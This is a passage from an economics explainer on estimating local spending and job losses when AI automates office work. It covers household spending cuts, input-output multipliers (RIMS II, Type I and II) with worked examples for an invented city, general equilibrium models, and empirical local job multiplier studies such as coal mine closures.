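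The overlap between workplace and household spending can be large. Suppose the handler used to spend €10 a day near the office and is out of work for 100 working days. The station district loses €1,000. If the household's total spending falls by €1,500, other businesses lose the remaining €500. Adding the €1,000 to the €1,500 would count the office spending twice and give €2,500, which is two-thirds too high. The €500 is a net figure. If lunch at home costs €2 a day, the supermarket gains €200 and the other sellers lose €700.

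Spending in the station district can also fall by more than the household's total spending. A handler who moves straight to an equally paid job across town spends as much as before, but the station café permanently loses a customer. An estimate of lost demand should therefore start from lost trips if it covers a district and from lost income if it covers a country.

### High earners lose more and cut less

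Earlier automation mostly affected factory and routine clerical work. AI can also do some of the work of lawyers, analysts and managers, who spend more than most people, though how much more is disputed. *If I was 18 now, there is no way I would go* (Lichtenberg, 2026) repeats a claim from Citrini Research, the firm behind the "Ghost GDP" scenario, that white-collar workers hold about 50 percent of US jobs and account for 75 percent of discretionary spending. The article does not explain how the figure was calculated, and it looks too high because it would leave only a quarter of that spending for the other half of the workforce, all pensioners and everyone else without a job.

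Some white-collar workers, such as claims handlers, are not high earners. Moody's Analytics estimates that the top tenth of US earners account for about half of consumer spending, while the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey suggests roughly a quarter. The survey is known to undercount spending, and in a comparison that Ganong and Noel cite, it captured only 60 percent of the spending in the national accounts. If the top tenth do most of the missing spending, their share is higher than a quarter. But they fund some of their spending with investment income, which a layoff wouldn't stop.

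Households that account for a large share of spending don't necessarily account for an equally large share of the fall in spending when incomes drop. Greig and colleagues estimate that a typical household with high income and ample savings cuts spending by about 24 cents for each dollar of income it loses, while one with low income and little saved cuts it by over 50 cents. At these rates, a manager who loses €30,000 of household income would cut spending by €7,200, less than the €7,800 cut by the handler who lost €15,600.

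Savings appear to matter more than salary in determining how much households cut their spending. One group in the bank data had a median income of $7,440 a month but only enough savings for about four days' spending. When income fell by more than 30 percent, households with little saved cut their spending by about twice as large a percentage as those with ample savings, whatever their income. An analyst who picks m from a person's job title may therefore get it badly wrong.

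The median household with high income and high savings had only about two months' spending in its current and savings accounts, though half of this group also had investments. So the 24-cent figure is probably about right for a short spell out of work but too low for a long one. If the manager's m rises to 0.5, the spending cut grows to €15,000.

Aladangady, Duque Gabriel and Wix (2026), in *Measuring Consumption with Credit Card Data*, offer some indirect support. They found that people in low-income US counties cut their card spending more than people in high-income ones after the Federal Reserve tightened monetary policy. Monetary tightening is a different kind of shock from a layoff, though, and their data assign spending to the cardholder's home address, so they can't show losses at the station café.

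### Cutting back out of fear

Some people who keep their jobs will also spend less, because they think they might be next. Economists call this precautionary saving. The total could be large because there are so many of these people. If the insurer's 1,500 remaining handlers each take home €28,000 and save one percentage point more of it, together they spend €420,000 less a year. That is nearly a third of the €1.38 million cut by the 500 who left, and saving three percentage points more would nearly match it.

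There is little evidence that fear of losing work is changing how households spend. ABA Banking Journal's *Survey* (2026) reports a J.D. Power poll in which 18 percent of US consumers said they were "highly stressed" about job security, and links such worries to changes in spending habits, but the same people were also worried about rising prices. PYMNTS's *New Data* (2026) found American workers more confident of keeping their jobs than of finding another, and connects weak hiring with delays in major purchases. If so, fear would reduce sales at car dealers and furniture shops before cafés, and some of those purchases would only be postponed.

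Albert Edwards, a Société Générale strategist known for his pessimism, expects a larger effect. Lichtenberg quotes him as warning that the US saving rate, at 3.6 percent, could rise as people grow cautious. If income stayed the same, each percentage point increase would reduce consumer spending by about 1 percent. But the bank records give a reason to doubt that people save much out of fear. Households out of work for five months had about a 75 percent chance of losing their benefits before finding a job, but on average they barely cut their spending in advance. Employed people with more money to spare may behave differently.

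Studies of job loss can't show how much households cut spending for fear of losing work, because they usually compare people who lost their jobs with people who kept them. If both groups cut back out of fear, the comparison misses the cut they share. Greig and colleagues found that in the Great Recession unemployed households cut their spending only somewhat more than employed ones did. Falling house prices and tight credit could explain much of the cut by employed households, so it shouldn't all be attributed to fear. An analyst should enter precautionary saving as a separate line with a range that starts at zero.

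## Tracing lost spending through input-output tables

When claims handlers cut their spending, the businesses they bought from cut theirs too. A café that sells fewer breakfasts orders less bread, and the bakery orders less flour and may drop a shift. Analysts add up these later losses with an input-output table, which a statistical office compiles from records of what each industry bought and sold in a given year.

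*On input-output tables* (Gretton 2013), a staff note from Australia's Productivity Commission, describes how these tables are laid out. An industry's row shows who buys its output: other industries, which use it as an input, or final users such as households, governments and foreign customers. Its column shows what the industry spends on goods and services from other industries and on labour and capital. The row and the column each add up to the industry's total output.

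Dividing an industry's column by its output gives its input coefficients, the amounts the industry spends on each input per dollar of output. The table below gives them for an invented city with two industries. Office services include insurers and consultancies, and local services include cafés and cleaning firms. The last column shows where workers spend a dollar of wages.

| Paid to | By office services, per dollar of output | By local services, per dollar of output | By households, per dollar of wages |
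|---|---|---|---|
| Office services | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Local services | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Workers, as wages | 0.50 | 0.40 | none |
| Profits, taxes, saving and purchases from outside | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Customers outside the city buy $100 million of office services a year. To supply them, office firms buy $10 million of services from one another and $15 million from local firms. Those suppliers in turn buy $1.75 million of office services and $3 million of local services. A third round adds about $0.3 million of office services and $0.6 million of local services. With all the rounds included, office firms produce $112.1 million of services and local firms produce $18.7 million.

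A little algebra replaces the adding. Call the four coefficients for trade between the two industries the matrix A, the list of outputs x, and the list of final demands f. Output has to cover final demand plus whatever the industries use up themselves:

x = f + Ax, and therefore x = (I − A)⁻¹f

I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. Multiplying the inverse by f gives the sum of the rounds, f + Af + A²f and so on. The earlier formula for a feedback loop, €1 million/(1 − 0.3), is the same calculation with €1 million in place of f and 0.3 in place of A.

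With two industries, the inverse is easy to check by hand. I − A has 0.90 on the diagonal, −0.05 at top right and −0.15 at bottom left, so its determinant is 0.90 × 0.90 − 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.8025. An outside order of one dollar for office services requires 0.90/0.8025 = 1.1215 dollars of office output and 0.15/0.8025 = 0.1869 dollars of local output. Scaling the order up to $100 million gives the totals above.

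### Type I and Type II multipliers

The two figures add up to 1.31, which is the Type I output multiplier for office services. A Type I multiplier covers the industry and its suppliers. A Type II multiplier also covers what workers spend out of their pay.

To calculate a Type II multiplier, the analyst treats households as one more industry, which sells labour and buys goods. Office firms pay 50 cents in wages per dollar of output, and workers spend 40 percent of that, or 20 cents, on local services. Office firms also spend 15 cents directly on local services, which brings the total to 35 cents. Adding workers' spending also raises the other three coefficients, from 0.10 to 0.125 for office firms' purchases from each other, from 0.05 to 0.07 for local firms' purchases from office firms, and from 0.10 to 0.26 for local firms' purchases from each other.

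| $ million | Type I: office | Type I: local | Type II: office | Type II: local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside order | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Round 1 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 35.0 |
| Round 2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Round 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| All later rounds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Total output | 112.1 | 18.7 | 118.8 | 56.2 |

Some columns are off by 0.1 because of rounding. The Type II multiplier is 1.75. Local services sell three times as much as in the Type I calculation, so most of their business depends on people spending their wages. From the second round on, each Type II round is about 0.36 times the one before, and this ratio is the city's feedback gain.

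In real tables, the spillover into any one local industry is small. Of the 240 jobs that Bess and Ambargis attribute to an extra $10 million in tuition at the university near Austin, 149 are in education itself, 12 in retail, and 9 in restaurants and bars.

Their figures come from the Regional Input-Output Modeling System (RIMS II), which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) maintains. According to BEA's *Benchmark Update of the Regional Input-Output Modeling System*, the model deducts taxes at each state's average rate and saving at the national rate. In 2017, this left 81.8 cents of each additional dollar to spend nationally, ranging from 78.4 cents in New York to 85.3 in Mississippi. At the national rate, a household that lost a €40,000 salary would spend €32,700 less, compared with the first-year cut of €1,500 to €7,800 calculated earlier. Applying a Type II multiplier to lost pay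 can therefore exaggerate the first year's loss by a factor of four to twenty.

RIMS II also treats profits as leakage, because it is not possible to know in general where or when owners will spend them. If an insurer pays a dollar less in wages and a dollar more to its owners, the model shows a loss to the region even when the owners live there. BEA suggests estimating how much of the profit reaches households in the region and applying the model's household multiplier to that amount separately.

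### What the multipliers take for granted

Bess and Ambargis list the assumptions behind RIMS II, mostly with examples of businesses that expand. The last column below shows how the same reasoning applies to a contraction.

| Assumption | What it implies when sales fall | Likely error in an estimate of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed input proportions | A café with 10 percent fewer sales buys 10 percent less bread and 10 percent less labour | Too high if the café keeps its staff through slow mornings |
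| Fixed prices | Nobody cuts prices to win customers back | Too high |
| No supply limits | Workers and floor space that one business gives up find no other use | Too high, unless jobs are scarce everywhere |
| No time dimension | The full loss has no date, though many analysts put it in the first year | Too high in the first year |
| No feedback between regions | When the city buys less from its suburbs, the suburbs go on buying as much from the city | Too low |

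RIMS II also estimates how much an area buys from its own firms. If an industry's share of local earnings is at least as large as its share of national earnings, the model treats local firms as able to meet any extra local demand for its output. A city with many bakeries would then appear to supply all its cafés' bread, even if the cafés buy from a wholesaler two hundred miles away. This error, too, makes local losses look larger than they are.

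Since most of these errors go the same way, many analysts treat the results as upper bounds. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) went further and stopped publishing multipliers after its 1998–99 tables. Its *Australian National Accounts* (2017) explains that users had mostly applied them in bids for government assistance to particular industries or projects. ABS considers the multipliers likely to overstate impacts significantly. Gretton suspects that all such claims together would add up to much more than the whole Australian economy.

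Calling the Type II estimate an upper bound is still too strong. REMI, a company that sells a more elaborate regional model, has published a comparison for 1,000 extra food-manufacturing jobs in Massachusetts. For each job added, the Type I calculation gives 0.5 further jobs, Type II about 0.9, and REMI's full model about 2.0. The full model includes changes in investment, government spending, prices and the labour supply, which in this case more than offset whatever the simpler calculation overstates. A vendor's single example isn't much evidence about the real world, but it shows that a richer model can give a larger answer than a Type II multiplier. The same responses could also make the losses larger in a shrinking city, where people leave and builders stop building.

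A forecast from the Latrobe Valley in Australia shows another limit. The state of Victoria restructured and privatised its electricity industry there in the early 1990s. Gretton describes how a welfare organisation, citing a 1983 input-output study, argued that every job lost in the industry led to the loss of another 2.6 in the region. Employment in the valley fell by about 3,900, or 14 percent, between 1991 and 1996. It rose by 1,200 by 2001, still below its 1991 level, and by a further 4,100 by 2011, which took it above that level. This doesn't refute the 2.6, because nobody knows how many jobs the valley would have had without the closures. But an analyst who used the multiplier to forecast the region's eventual employment would have been badly wrong.

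### Automation is not a fall in demand

A larger difficulty would remain even with better data on leakage or timing. An input-output multiplier estimates what happens when customers buy more or less of an industry's output. Arora (2025), writing as BEA's director, calls this change in final demand a critical input, which the user has to supply. Bess and Ambargis give the example of a tractor manufacturer that lays off 100 people because it sells fewer tractors. The manufacturer will also buy less steel, fewer tyres and less electricity, and the multiplier is meant for that case.

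When an insurer automates claims processing, it settles as many claims as before and its customers still pay their premiums, so final demand stays the same. But the insurer now uses less labour, floor space and catering, and more computing, which changes its column in the input-output table. The standard multiplier is calculated from the old column. According to BEA's *RIMS II Online Order and Delivery System*, even the multipliers released in May 2026 use national tables for 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

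The invented city shows how much this matters. Suppose automation cuts office wages from 0.50 to 0.40 per dollar of output and office firms' purchases from local services from 0.15 to 0.13. Outside demand stays at $100 million. The 12 cents saved per dollar leave the city, as fees to an AI supplier or as profits for owners elsewhere. The amount that reaches local services from each dollar of office output, directly and through workers' spending, falls from 0.35 to 0.13 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.29. The amount that returns to office services falls from 0.125 to 0.12. The outputs then have to satisfy

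office = 100 + 0.12 × office + 0.07 × local

local = 0.29 × office + 0.26 × local

From the second equation, local output is 0.392 times office output. Substituting this into the first equation gives an output of 117.3 for office services and 46.0 for local services.

When office payroll has fallen by a fifth, an analyst using a standard multiplier would enter a 20 percent fall in demand. Every figure for the city would then fall by 20 percent.

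| $ million | Office services | Local services | Total output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 118.8 | 56.2 | 175.0 | |
| Automation, saving leaves the city | 117.3 | 46.0 | 163.3 | −11.7 |
| Same event treated as a 20 percent fall in demand | 95.0 | 44.9 | 140.0 | −35.0 |
| Automation, half the saving spent on local services | 118.1 | 55.9 | 174.0 | −1.0 |

The standard method wrongly triples the loss of total output. Nearly all of the excess is in the office industry itself, where the method shows a $23.8 million loss of sales instead of the actual $1.5 million. For local services, the standard method gives a loss of $11.2 million, close to the correct $10.2 million, because both calculations remove about the same amount of office pay. An analyst interested only in cafés might therefore get a usable estimate from the standard method here, though partly by luck. If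 the office firms had kept all their local contracts and saved only on wages, local services would have lost $6.9 million, and the standard method would have overstated that loss by about 60 percent.

The contracts make up only 2 of the 12 cents saved, but they cause about a third of the loss to local services. All the money an office firm spends on a local caterer goes to a local business, whereas workers spend only 40 cents of each wage dollar at local businesses.

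Starting from lost jobs or lost pay doesn't avoid the problem. RIMS II includes multipliers that convert the earnings or jobs lost in one industry into a total for the region. In the invented city, the outside order pays $50 million in office wages directly and $81.9 million in wages altogether, so the earnings multiplier is 1.64. Automation removes $11.9 million of office pay at the old level of output. Multiplying by 1.64 implies that other workers lose a further $7.6 million. With the altered column, the further loss is $4.7 million. The multiplier overstates the loss because it equates each dollar of lost pay with two dollars of lost sales, and so includes cuts to everything those sales would have required.

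The last line of the table depends on who receives the saving, which is about $14.3 million a year at the old level of output. If half of it, $7.1 million, goes to local services, their output recovers to 55.9. The recovery is almost complete because 6 of the 12 cents saved used to reach local services, 2 as contracts and 4 as workers' spending. Office workers such as claims handlers still earn about a fifth less than before, while pay in local services such as cafés is nearly back to its old level. The calculation does not show whether owners and customers would spend that much of the saving locally.

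### Getting a usable answer from standard multipliers

Few analysts can rewrite the columns of an official table, so most buy finished multipliers. RIMS II multipliers for all industries in one region cost $520. An analyst can still use these multipliers by leaving out the automated industry and starting from the businesses that lose sales. Bess and Ambargis recommend a similar method, which they call a bill-of-goods approach, for any firm whose purchases differ from its industry's average. The analyst lists what the firm buys, including labour, and applies the multiplier for each supplying industry.

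In the invented city, local services lose $2.4 million of contracts and $4.8 million of spending by office workers, and office services lose $0.6 million of spending by their own workers. Putting those amounts through the old table gives outputs of 117.3 and 45.8, compared with the exact 117.3 and 46.0. The small difference is there because the old table's later rounds are still based on the old office payroll.

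This approach also lets the analyst replace the model's spending rate with a better one. For the insurer with 500 displaced handlers, the household calculation would start from the €1.38 million they cut from their spending in the first year, minus whatever they would have spent outside the area, rather than from the €20 million payroll. The analyst enters the lost catering and cleaning contracts as separate lines. Type II multipliers are appropriate for these lines because they now add only the spending of café workers, cleaners and others further along the chain.

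Bess and Ambargis suggest a Type I multiplier as the more conservative choice for layoffs where benefits replace part of the pay. It is too conservative for office automation because it leaves out household spending. With the altered column, it puts the loss to local services in the invented city at only $2.5 million, about a quarter of the full effect.

RIMS II multipliers apply to changes in final demand measured at producers' prices, which exclude transport costs and shop margins. If households spend $100 less at the supermarket, the supermarket's own lost output is only its margin on those goods. Wholesalers, hauliers and food producers, many of them outside the city, lose the rest. A restaurant produces the meals it sells, so their full price counts as its output. A dollar less spent on eating out therefore usually hurts the local economy more than a dollar less spent on groceries.

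Choosing an industry also involves a compromise. RIMS II offers 406 detailed industries or 62 broad ones. The detailed ones match the firm more closely but often use older data. When no industry fits, Bess and Ambargis advise against averaging the multipliers of several. The bill-of-goods approach is again the alternative, although the purchasing records it needs can be hard to get from an employer that is cutting costs.

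### Studies that changed the columns

For more than forty years, economists have modelled automation by changing the coefficients in input-output tables. *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* (Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori, 1987) traces the first attempt for microelectronics to an Austrian team in 1981. Wassily Leontief, who invented input-output analysis, and Duchin then applied the method to the United States in *The future impact of automation on workers*, which covered office work among other sectors.

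Ayres and colleagues praise the method for following effects from one sector to the next, but they raise many objections. Neither study allowed lower costs to bring in more customers. The American one, published in 1986, relied on tables for 1967, 1972 and 1977. An input-output coefficient also describes an industry's average technology, and a new system in a few advanced firms may change that average by less than the margin of error. This last problem applies to AI in the early years of its use, because a table compiled today would combine insurers that have automated their claims with many that have not.

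*Economy 4.0* (Eder, Koller and Mahlberg, 2021) addresses some of these problems for Austria. The study adjusts the 2015 table step by step to represent ten years of digitalisation. It raises purchases of IT services per unit of output by between 6 and 135 percent, depending on how digital an industry already was. It cuts materials and logistics by around 1 percent, and labour according to how replaceable each occupation was. The model then calculates outputs, lowers prices to reflect the lower costs, increases household purchases in response, and recalculates outputs.

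| Extra productivity growth per year | Do wages rise with productivity? | GDP in 2030 | Full-time equivalent jobs in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 percent | Yes | +2.1% | −29,560 (−0.8%) |
| 0.64 percent | Yes | +2.1% | −150,350 (−4.1%) |
| 0.32 percent | No | +1.6% | −43,980 (−1.2%) |
| 0.64 percent | No | +1.1% | −177,470 (−4.8%) |

All figures compare Austria in 2030 with a scenario in which its technology stayed as it was in 2015. Output rises and employment falls in all four cases. A standard multiplier can't produce this combination because it ties jobs to output. When workers don't share in the productivity gains through higher pay, they buy less, and GDP rises by less even though prices fall further.

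The growth in output is a weaker result than it looks because Eder and colleagues assumed that new digital products would raise exports and increase household spending on goods by 2 percent and on services by 3 percent. They acknowledge that these assumed increases account for most of the extra GDP in the two cases with rising wages. Hotels and restaurants gain 810 jobs in the first case, but anyone who doubts the new products has good reason to doubt those jobs. The paper also reviews two German studies that used the same kind of model. One found 570,000 fewer jobs after digitalisation, and the other found 250,000 more. The algebra is the same in each, so the difference comes from the inputs.

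### Letting prices and wages move

A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model starts from the same tables and adds prices that adjust until supply matches demand in every market. If automation makes insurance cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. Displaced handlers push down wages for similar work, and other employers hire some of them. Firms can also change their mix of inputs, which an input-output model holds fixed. The ABS recommends CGE models for impact studies.

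Evidence from past productivity growth suggests that the price channel matters. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, followed 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. Industries with faster productivity growth lost jobs relative to others, while the industries that bought from them gained jobs. The two effects were almost the same size per standard deviation of productivity growth. RIMS II leaves out the gain in buying industries because it traces effects only backwards, from a producer to its suppliers.

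Autor and Salomons found no clear effect on employment at suppliers whose customers became more productive. One explanation is that the customers bought less from suppliers per unit of output but sold more units. This should reassure caterers only slightly, because the estimate averages over suppliers of every kind, from machine makers to cleaning firms, and includes all productivity growth, whether or not it replaced workers. There is also weak evidence that suppliers' nominal value added fell.

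General equilibrium models have their own drawback for studying lost spending, because many of them assume that everyone who wants work finds it. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for example, fixes the number of workers and lets the wage adjust until all of them have jobs, so "displacement" means that tasks pass from people to capital while headcount stays the same. That is a reasonable way to study public finances in the long run. But nobody in the model spends six months on unemployment benefits, so it can't be used to estimate what the station café loses during those months.

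In Banerjee and Wang's regional model, automation can reduce both wages and employment. The wage falls when automation reduces the demand for labour, and people stop working once it no longer covers what they give up by going to work, such as time for childcare or cooking. Local businesses lose sales because some people earn less and others have left work. In the model, everyone who is out of work has chosen not to work at the going wage, although a laid-off claims handler would not usually describe being out of work as a choice.

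Production-network models keep more of the industry detail. *Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (Dueñas and Mandel, 2026) simulates 163 industries in 49 countries and regions, with one representative firm for each industry in each place, nearly 8,000 in all. The simulation makes digital suppliers more productive and lets prices, purchases and employment adjust gradually instead of jumping to a new equilibrium. Workers move towards better-paid industries, and move more easily between industries that use similar inputs, a proxy for similar skills.

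In the simulations, gross output and GDP both rise, gross output by more, and prices fall. Digital industries draw workers from other industries, in several countries largely from services, and value added falls in some industries in some countries. The pressure on workers to change industry persists, and Dueñas and Mandel see a risk of unemployment where people can't make the move. They can't quantify that risk because they hold total labour in each country fixed. They also assume the productivity gain rather than estimate what AI will deliver.

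These models need more data and often lose geographical detail. A CGE model needs an estimate for every response it allows, such as how readily insurers replace staff with software when software gets cheaper, and for AI there is little history to base those estimates on. Bess and Ambargis note that the complexity usually limits modellers to a few broad industries, so cafés would be grouped under something like "services". The network model avoids that problem but has no unit smaller than a country for most of the economies it covers. To estimate the effect on one city, an analyst will usually have to go back to a regional table, enter the lost sales business by business, and vary the wages and prices by hand.

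## What past local job gains and losses show

An input-output table lets an analyst calculate what losing 500 office jobs should do to the rest of a city. Economists have also studied cities that actually gained or lost traded jobs. Their estimates include responses that the tables leave out, such as changes in rent and migration. But most of the evidence comes from factories and mines, and the estimates range from about 0.2 to about five additional local jobs per traded job.

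### How to measure a local job multiplier

Economists look for changes in traded employment that began outside a city, because comparing growing cities with shrinking ones would mislead. A well-run city may attract both software firms and restaurants, and the restaurants would then seem to depend on the software firms.

Most of them use a shift-share instrument. It predicts a city's traded job growth from the industries the city had at the start of the period and from how those industries did in the rest of the country:

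predicted growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here s is an industry's share of the city's traded jobs at the start, and g is the growth of that industry's employment elsewhere.

Suppose one city has 80 percent of its traded jobs in steel and 20 percent in software, and another city has the reverse. Over ten years, steel jobs in the rest of the country fall 20 percent and software jobs grow 30 percent. The formula predicts a 10 percent fall in traded jobs for the steel city and a 20 percent rise for the software city. If local-service jobs then fall 3 percent in the steel city and rise 7 percent in the software city, a 30-point gap in traded jobs has produced a 10-point gap in local ones. The elasticity is 10/30, or 0.33.

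The economist converts this estimate into a multiplier by multiplying it by the number of local jobs per traded job. If there are five local jobs for each traded job, an estimate of 0.33 implies about 1.7 additional local jobs for each additional traded job. Actual traded employment never changes exactly as the instrument predicts, so the regression uses only the predicted part of the change.

The method assumes that steel cities and software cities would otherwise have had similar growth in local services. If people were also moving to the software cities for the weather, the estimate would be too high.

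### Estimates for the United States and Europe

Moretti (2010) applied this method to US metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2000, with manufacturing as the traded sector. According to *Local multipliers and human capital in the United States and Sweden* (Moretti and Thulin, 2013), each additional manufacturing job led to 1.59 additional local jobs, and each high-tech job led to 4.9. In Sweden, Moretti and Thulin found that the average traded job led to only 0.48 additional local jobs, but a traded job held by a graduate led to about 3.

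Later US estimates are mostly lower. *Local multipliers in United States cities* (van Dijk, 2015) reproduced Moretti's 1.59 exactly, then changed several of the choices behind it and got 0.84. *Local Job Multipliers in the United States* (Bartik and Sotherland, 2019) used much finer industry data and followed the effects over time. It found that each new job in a local labour market, the area within which people commute, led to 0.3 to 0.8 others in the long run. *Local job multipliers revisited* (Osman and Kemeny, 2022) found half a local job per traded job and less than one per high-tech job. *Local employment multipliers in U.S. cities* (van Dijk, 2017) is an exception, with an estimate of 1.6 to 1.7.

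*Local high-tech job multipliers in Europe* (Goos, Konings and Vandeweyer, 2018) has the largest estimates for an average region. It covers 227 regions and counts everyone in high-tech industries as a high-tech worker, along with scientists, engineers and programmers in other industries. Each high-tech job led to about four others, or five in some versions of the calculation.

| Study | Where | First job | Additional jobs |
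|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti | US metropolitan areas | Manufacturing | 1.59 |
| Moretti | US metropolitan areas | High-tech | 4.9 |
| Moretti and Thulin | Sweden without Stockholm | Mostly manufacturing | 0.48 |
| Van Dijk, 2015 | US metropolitan areas | Manufacturing and traded services | 0.84 |
| Van Dijk, 2017 | US cities | Traded | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Bartik and Sotherland | US local labour markets | Any industry | 0.3 to 0.8, in all industries |
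| Osman and Kemeny | United States | Traded | 0.5 |
| Goos and colleagues | European regions | High-tech and technical | 3.9 to 4.4, including some outside local services |

It isn't always clear whether a paper's published figure counts the first job. Van Dijk (2018), in *Robustness of econometrically estimated local multipliers across different methods and data*, gives a range of 1.17 to 1.93 and compares it with 2.6 for Moretti. That 2.6 looks like Moretti's 1.59 plus the first job, which would make van Dijk's range 0.17 to 0.93 on the scale used here. But Bartik and Sotherland read van Dijk's preferred results as 0.88 and 1.40, and 1.40 is outside that range. For 500 claims handlers, a wrong guess about whether the first job is counted changes the estimate by 500 local jobs.

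### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the gap comes from technical choices that are easy to miss. Moretti counted finance and other traded services, along with farming and mining, as part of the local sector. When van Dijk corrected this and used both decades to convert the elasticity into jobs, the estimate fell from 1.59 to 1.03. Leaving each city out of the national growth rates used to predict its own growth lowered the 1.59 to 1.38 on its own, and weighting cities by their size at the start of each decade lowered it to 1.49 on its own. All the changes together gave 0.84. The 95 percent confidence intervals still overlap, at roughly 0.25 to 1.4 for van Dijk and 1.1 to 2.1 for Moretti.

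The number of local jobs a worker supports also depends on pay. Van Dijk's 2017 paper found 2.0 to 2.3 additional local jobs for each high-wage worker and no significant effect for low-wage workers. Osman and Kemeny also found that better-paid traded industries support more local jobs.

But pay alone can't plausibly explain a multiplier of five. Suppose an engineer takes home €60,000 and spends half of it on local services. That €30,000 would cover about one full-time café wage, even if none of it went to the café's rent or supplies. The other four jobs would have to come from further rounds of spending, from suppliers, or from other firms that move in to be near the first one. Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Realistic Local Job Multipliers*, found some evidence that firms cluster in this way. Each high-tech job led to 1.9 others in areas that already had a strong high-tech cluster, but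 only 0.7 in average areas.

The European estimate has a statistical weakness too. Goos and colleagues estimated about four additional jobs for each high-tech job gained when they used the instrument, but 1.15 when they simply compared regions without it. When they split Europe into four groups of countries, the instrumented effect was statistically significant only in the south, at 5.2 to 5.8 jobs. In northern and western Europe, one version gave a loss of 25 jobs for each high-tech job gained, with a standard error of 228. The instrument barely predicted high-tech growth there, so that estimate is uninformative. Analysts therefore have little reason to apply the European average to Stockholm or Amsterdam.

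Growth also raises costs, and not every method accounts for the jobs lost as a result. In an example from Bartik and Sotherland's longer paper, rising demand would add 1,000 manufacturing jobs to a city, but higher wages and land prices drive out 250 others. The net gain of 750 manufacturing jobs supports 750 local-service jobs. Moretti's method divides the service jobs by the net manufacturing jobs and gets a multiplier of 1. But a city that brings in a plant with 1,000 jobs gains 1,500 jobs in total, or only 0.5 additional jobs for each job at the plant.

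These costs take time to build up. In Bartik and Sotherland's estimates, each new job leads to 0.4 others almost immediately, 0.9 after two years and 0.5 after five, when higher costs have driven some employers away. The long-run figure is about 0.1 for a county and 0.9 for a state, because many suppliers and shops lie outside the county. Two careful studies can therefore produce different estimates because one covers two years and the other ten, or because they cover areas of different sizes.

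### What happened when the jobs went

Most of these regressions fit a single number to both growing and shrinking cities, which assumes that losing a job has an equal and opposite effect to gaining one. Coal mining allows a test of this assumption because the same counties went through a boom and a bust within twenty years.

*The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust* (Black, McKinnish and Sanders, 2004) compares 32 coal counties in Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia with 139 counties without coal in the same states. Regulatory changes and then the 1973 oil embargo pushed up coal prices, and mining employment in the coal counties grew 6.8 percent a year from 1970 to 1977. It shrank 7.8 percent a year from 1983 to 1989. Each mining job gained in the boom added 0.17 local jobs, while each one lost in the bust removed 0.35. Black and colleagues found no clear effect in either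 direction on other traded industries.

Appalachian coal collapsed again between 2011 and 2016, when cheap natural gas replaced it in power stations. The number of miners fell from 38,573 to 16,593. *The Local Economic Impact of Coal Mine Closures* (Nason, Scavette and Stephens, 2026) compared 81 counties where the number of active mines fell with 39 mining counties where it did not. By 2016, the closures had cut payroll employment by 4 percent, total wages by 8 percent and GDP by 14 percent. From 2011 to 2021, each lost coal job led to the loss of one other job.

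The newer estimate of one additional job lost for each mining job lost is about three times the 0.35 estimated for the 1980s. Nason and colleagues attribute the increase to miners' pay, which was 53 percent above the local average in 1986 and 102 percent above it in 2011. But miners' pay rose by only about a third relative to local pay. If the effect on local jobs rose in proportion, 0.35 would become 0.46. The two studies also count different jobs. The figure for the 1980s covers only businesses that sell locally, while the newer one covers every other job in the county. The later losses were mostly in mining itself and probably in industries that serve mines, such as transport. So the comparison doesn't show that each lost mining job now eliminates three times as many jobs in businesses that sell locally, such as cafés.

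Black and colleagues review three studies of US military base closures, all of which found surprisingly modest effects. In two, local retail sales rose, apparently because military retirees who had used the shops on the base now shopped in town. An office closure could have a similar effect if the office had a subsidised canteen and some of its staff stay in the district, though most would no longer come there.

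New public jobs can also displace private ones. Goos and colleagues cite a British study by Faggio and Overman in which each additional public-sector job created 0.5 jobs in construction and services but displaced 0.4 in manufacturing, with no identifiable effect on private employment overall. If cuts had the opposite effect, eliminating a public job would reduce employment in construction and services and raise it in manufacturing. But Faggio and Overman studied job creation, and the coal evidence is a reason not to assume that cuts simply reverse its effects.

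In the 2000s, when competition from Chinese imports hit many US factories, the link between manufacturing and other local jobs disappeared from the data. Daniel Hartley of the Cleveland Fed (2014) estimated the elasticity of other local jobs to manufacturing jobs at −0.4 for 2000 to 2006 and 0.2 for 2006 to 2011, neither distinguishable from zero. The housing boom may have hidden the losses by creating construction and retail jobs in the same places. Hartley thought it more likely that manufacturing had become too small a part of the traded sector to represent it well. Data centre construction could hide losses from AI while it lasts, as the housing boom may have done for factory losses.

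### Migration, rents and slow recovery

Local multipliers depend heavily on whether people move. When a city gains traded jobs, workers from elsewhere fill many of the new café and shop jobs and spend their wages in the city too. *Local Multipliers, Unemployment and Migration* found 1.02 additional local jobs per traded job in US cities, but no significant gain for existing residents. *Local Multipliers, Mobility, and Agglomeration Economies* (2017) found that the multiplier disappears where few people move. Low mobility may also help explain Sweden's smaller multiplier.

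Migration is the most likely reason that each job lost in the coal bust hurt the local economy more than each job gained in the boom helped it. Black and colleagues found that population responded much more strongly to the bust than to the boom. In the earlier example, a displaced claims handler who stays in the city for a year without work cuts household spending by €7,800. If the household moves away, the city loses all of the household's spending there, including what benefits and savings would have covered. An analyst studying one city should therefore estimate how many households will leave and count their spending separately. Most of that spending moves elsewhere in the country, so it is not a national loss.

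People leaving the labour force or the area can also make a recovery look better than it is. Mine closures left the unemployment rate in affected counties 0.9 percentage points higher in 2016 than it would otherwise have been, but only 0.6 points higher in 2021. Nason and colleagues found that the effect shrank because the labour force did, not because more people found work. The same caution applies to a study they cite in which unemployment returned to normal two years after US mines closed.

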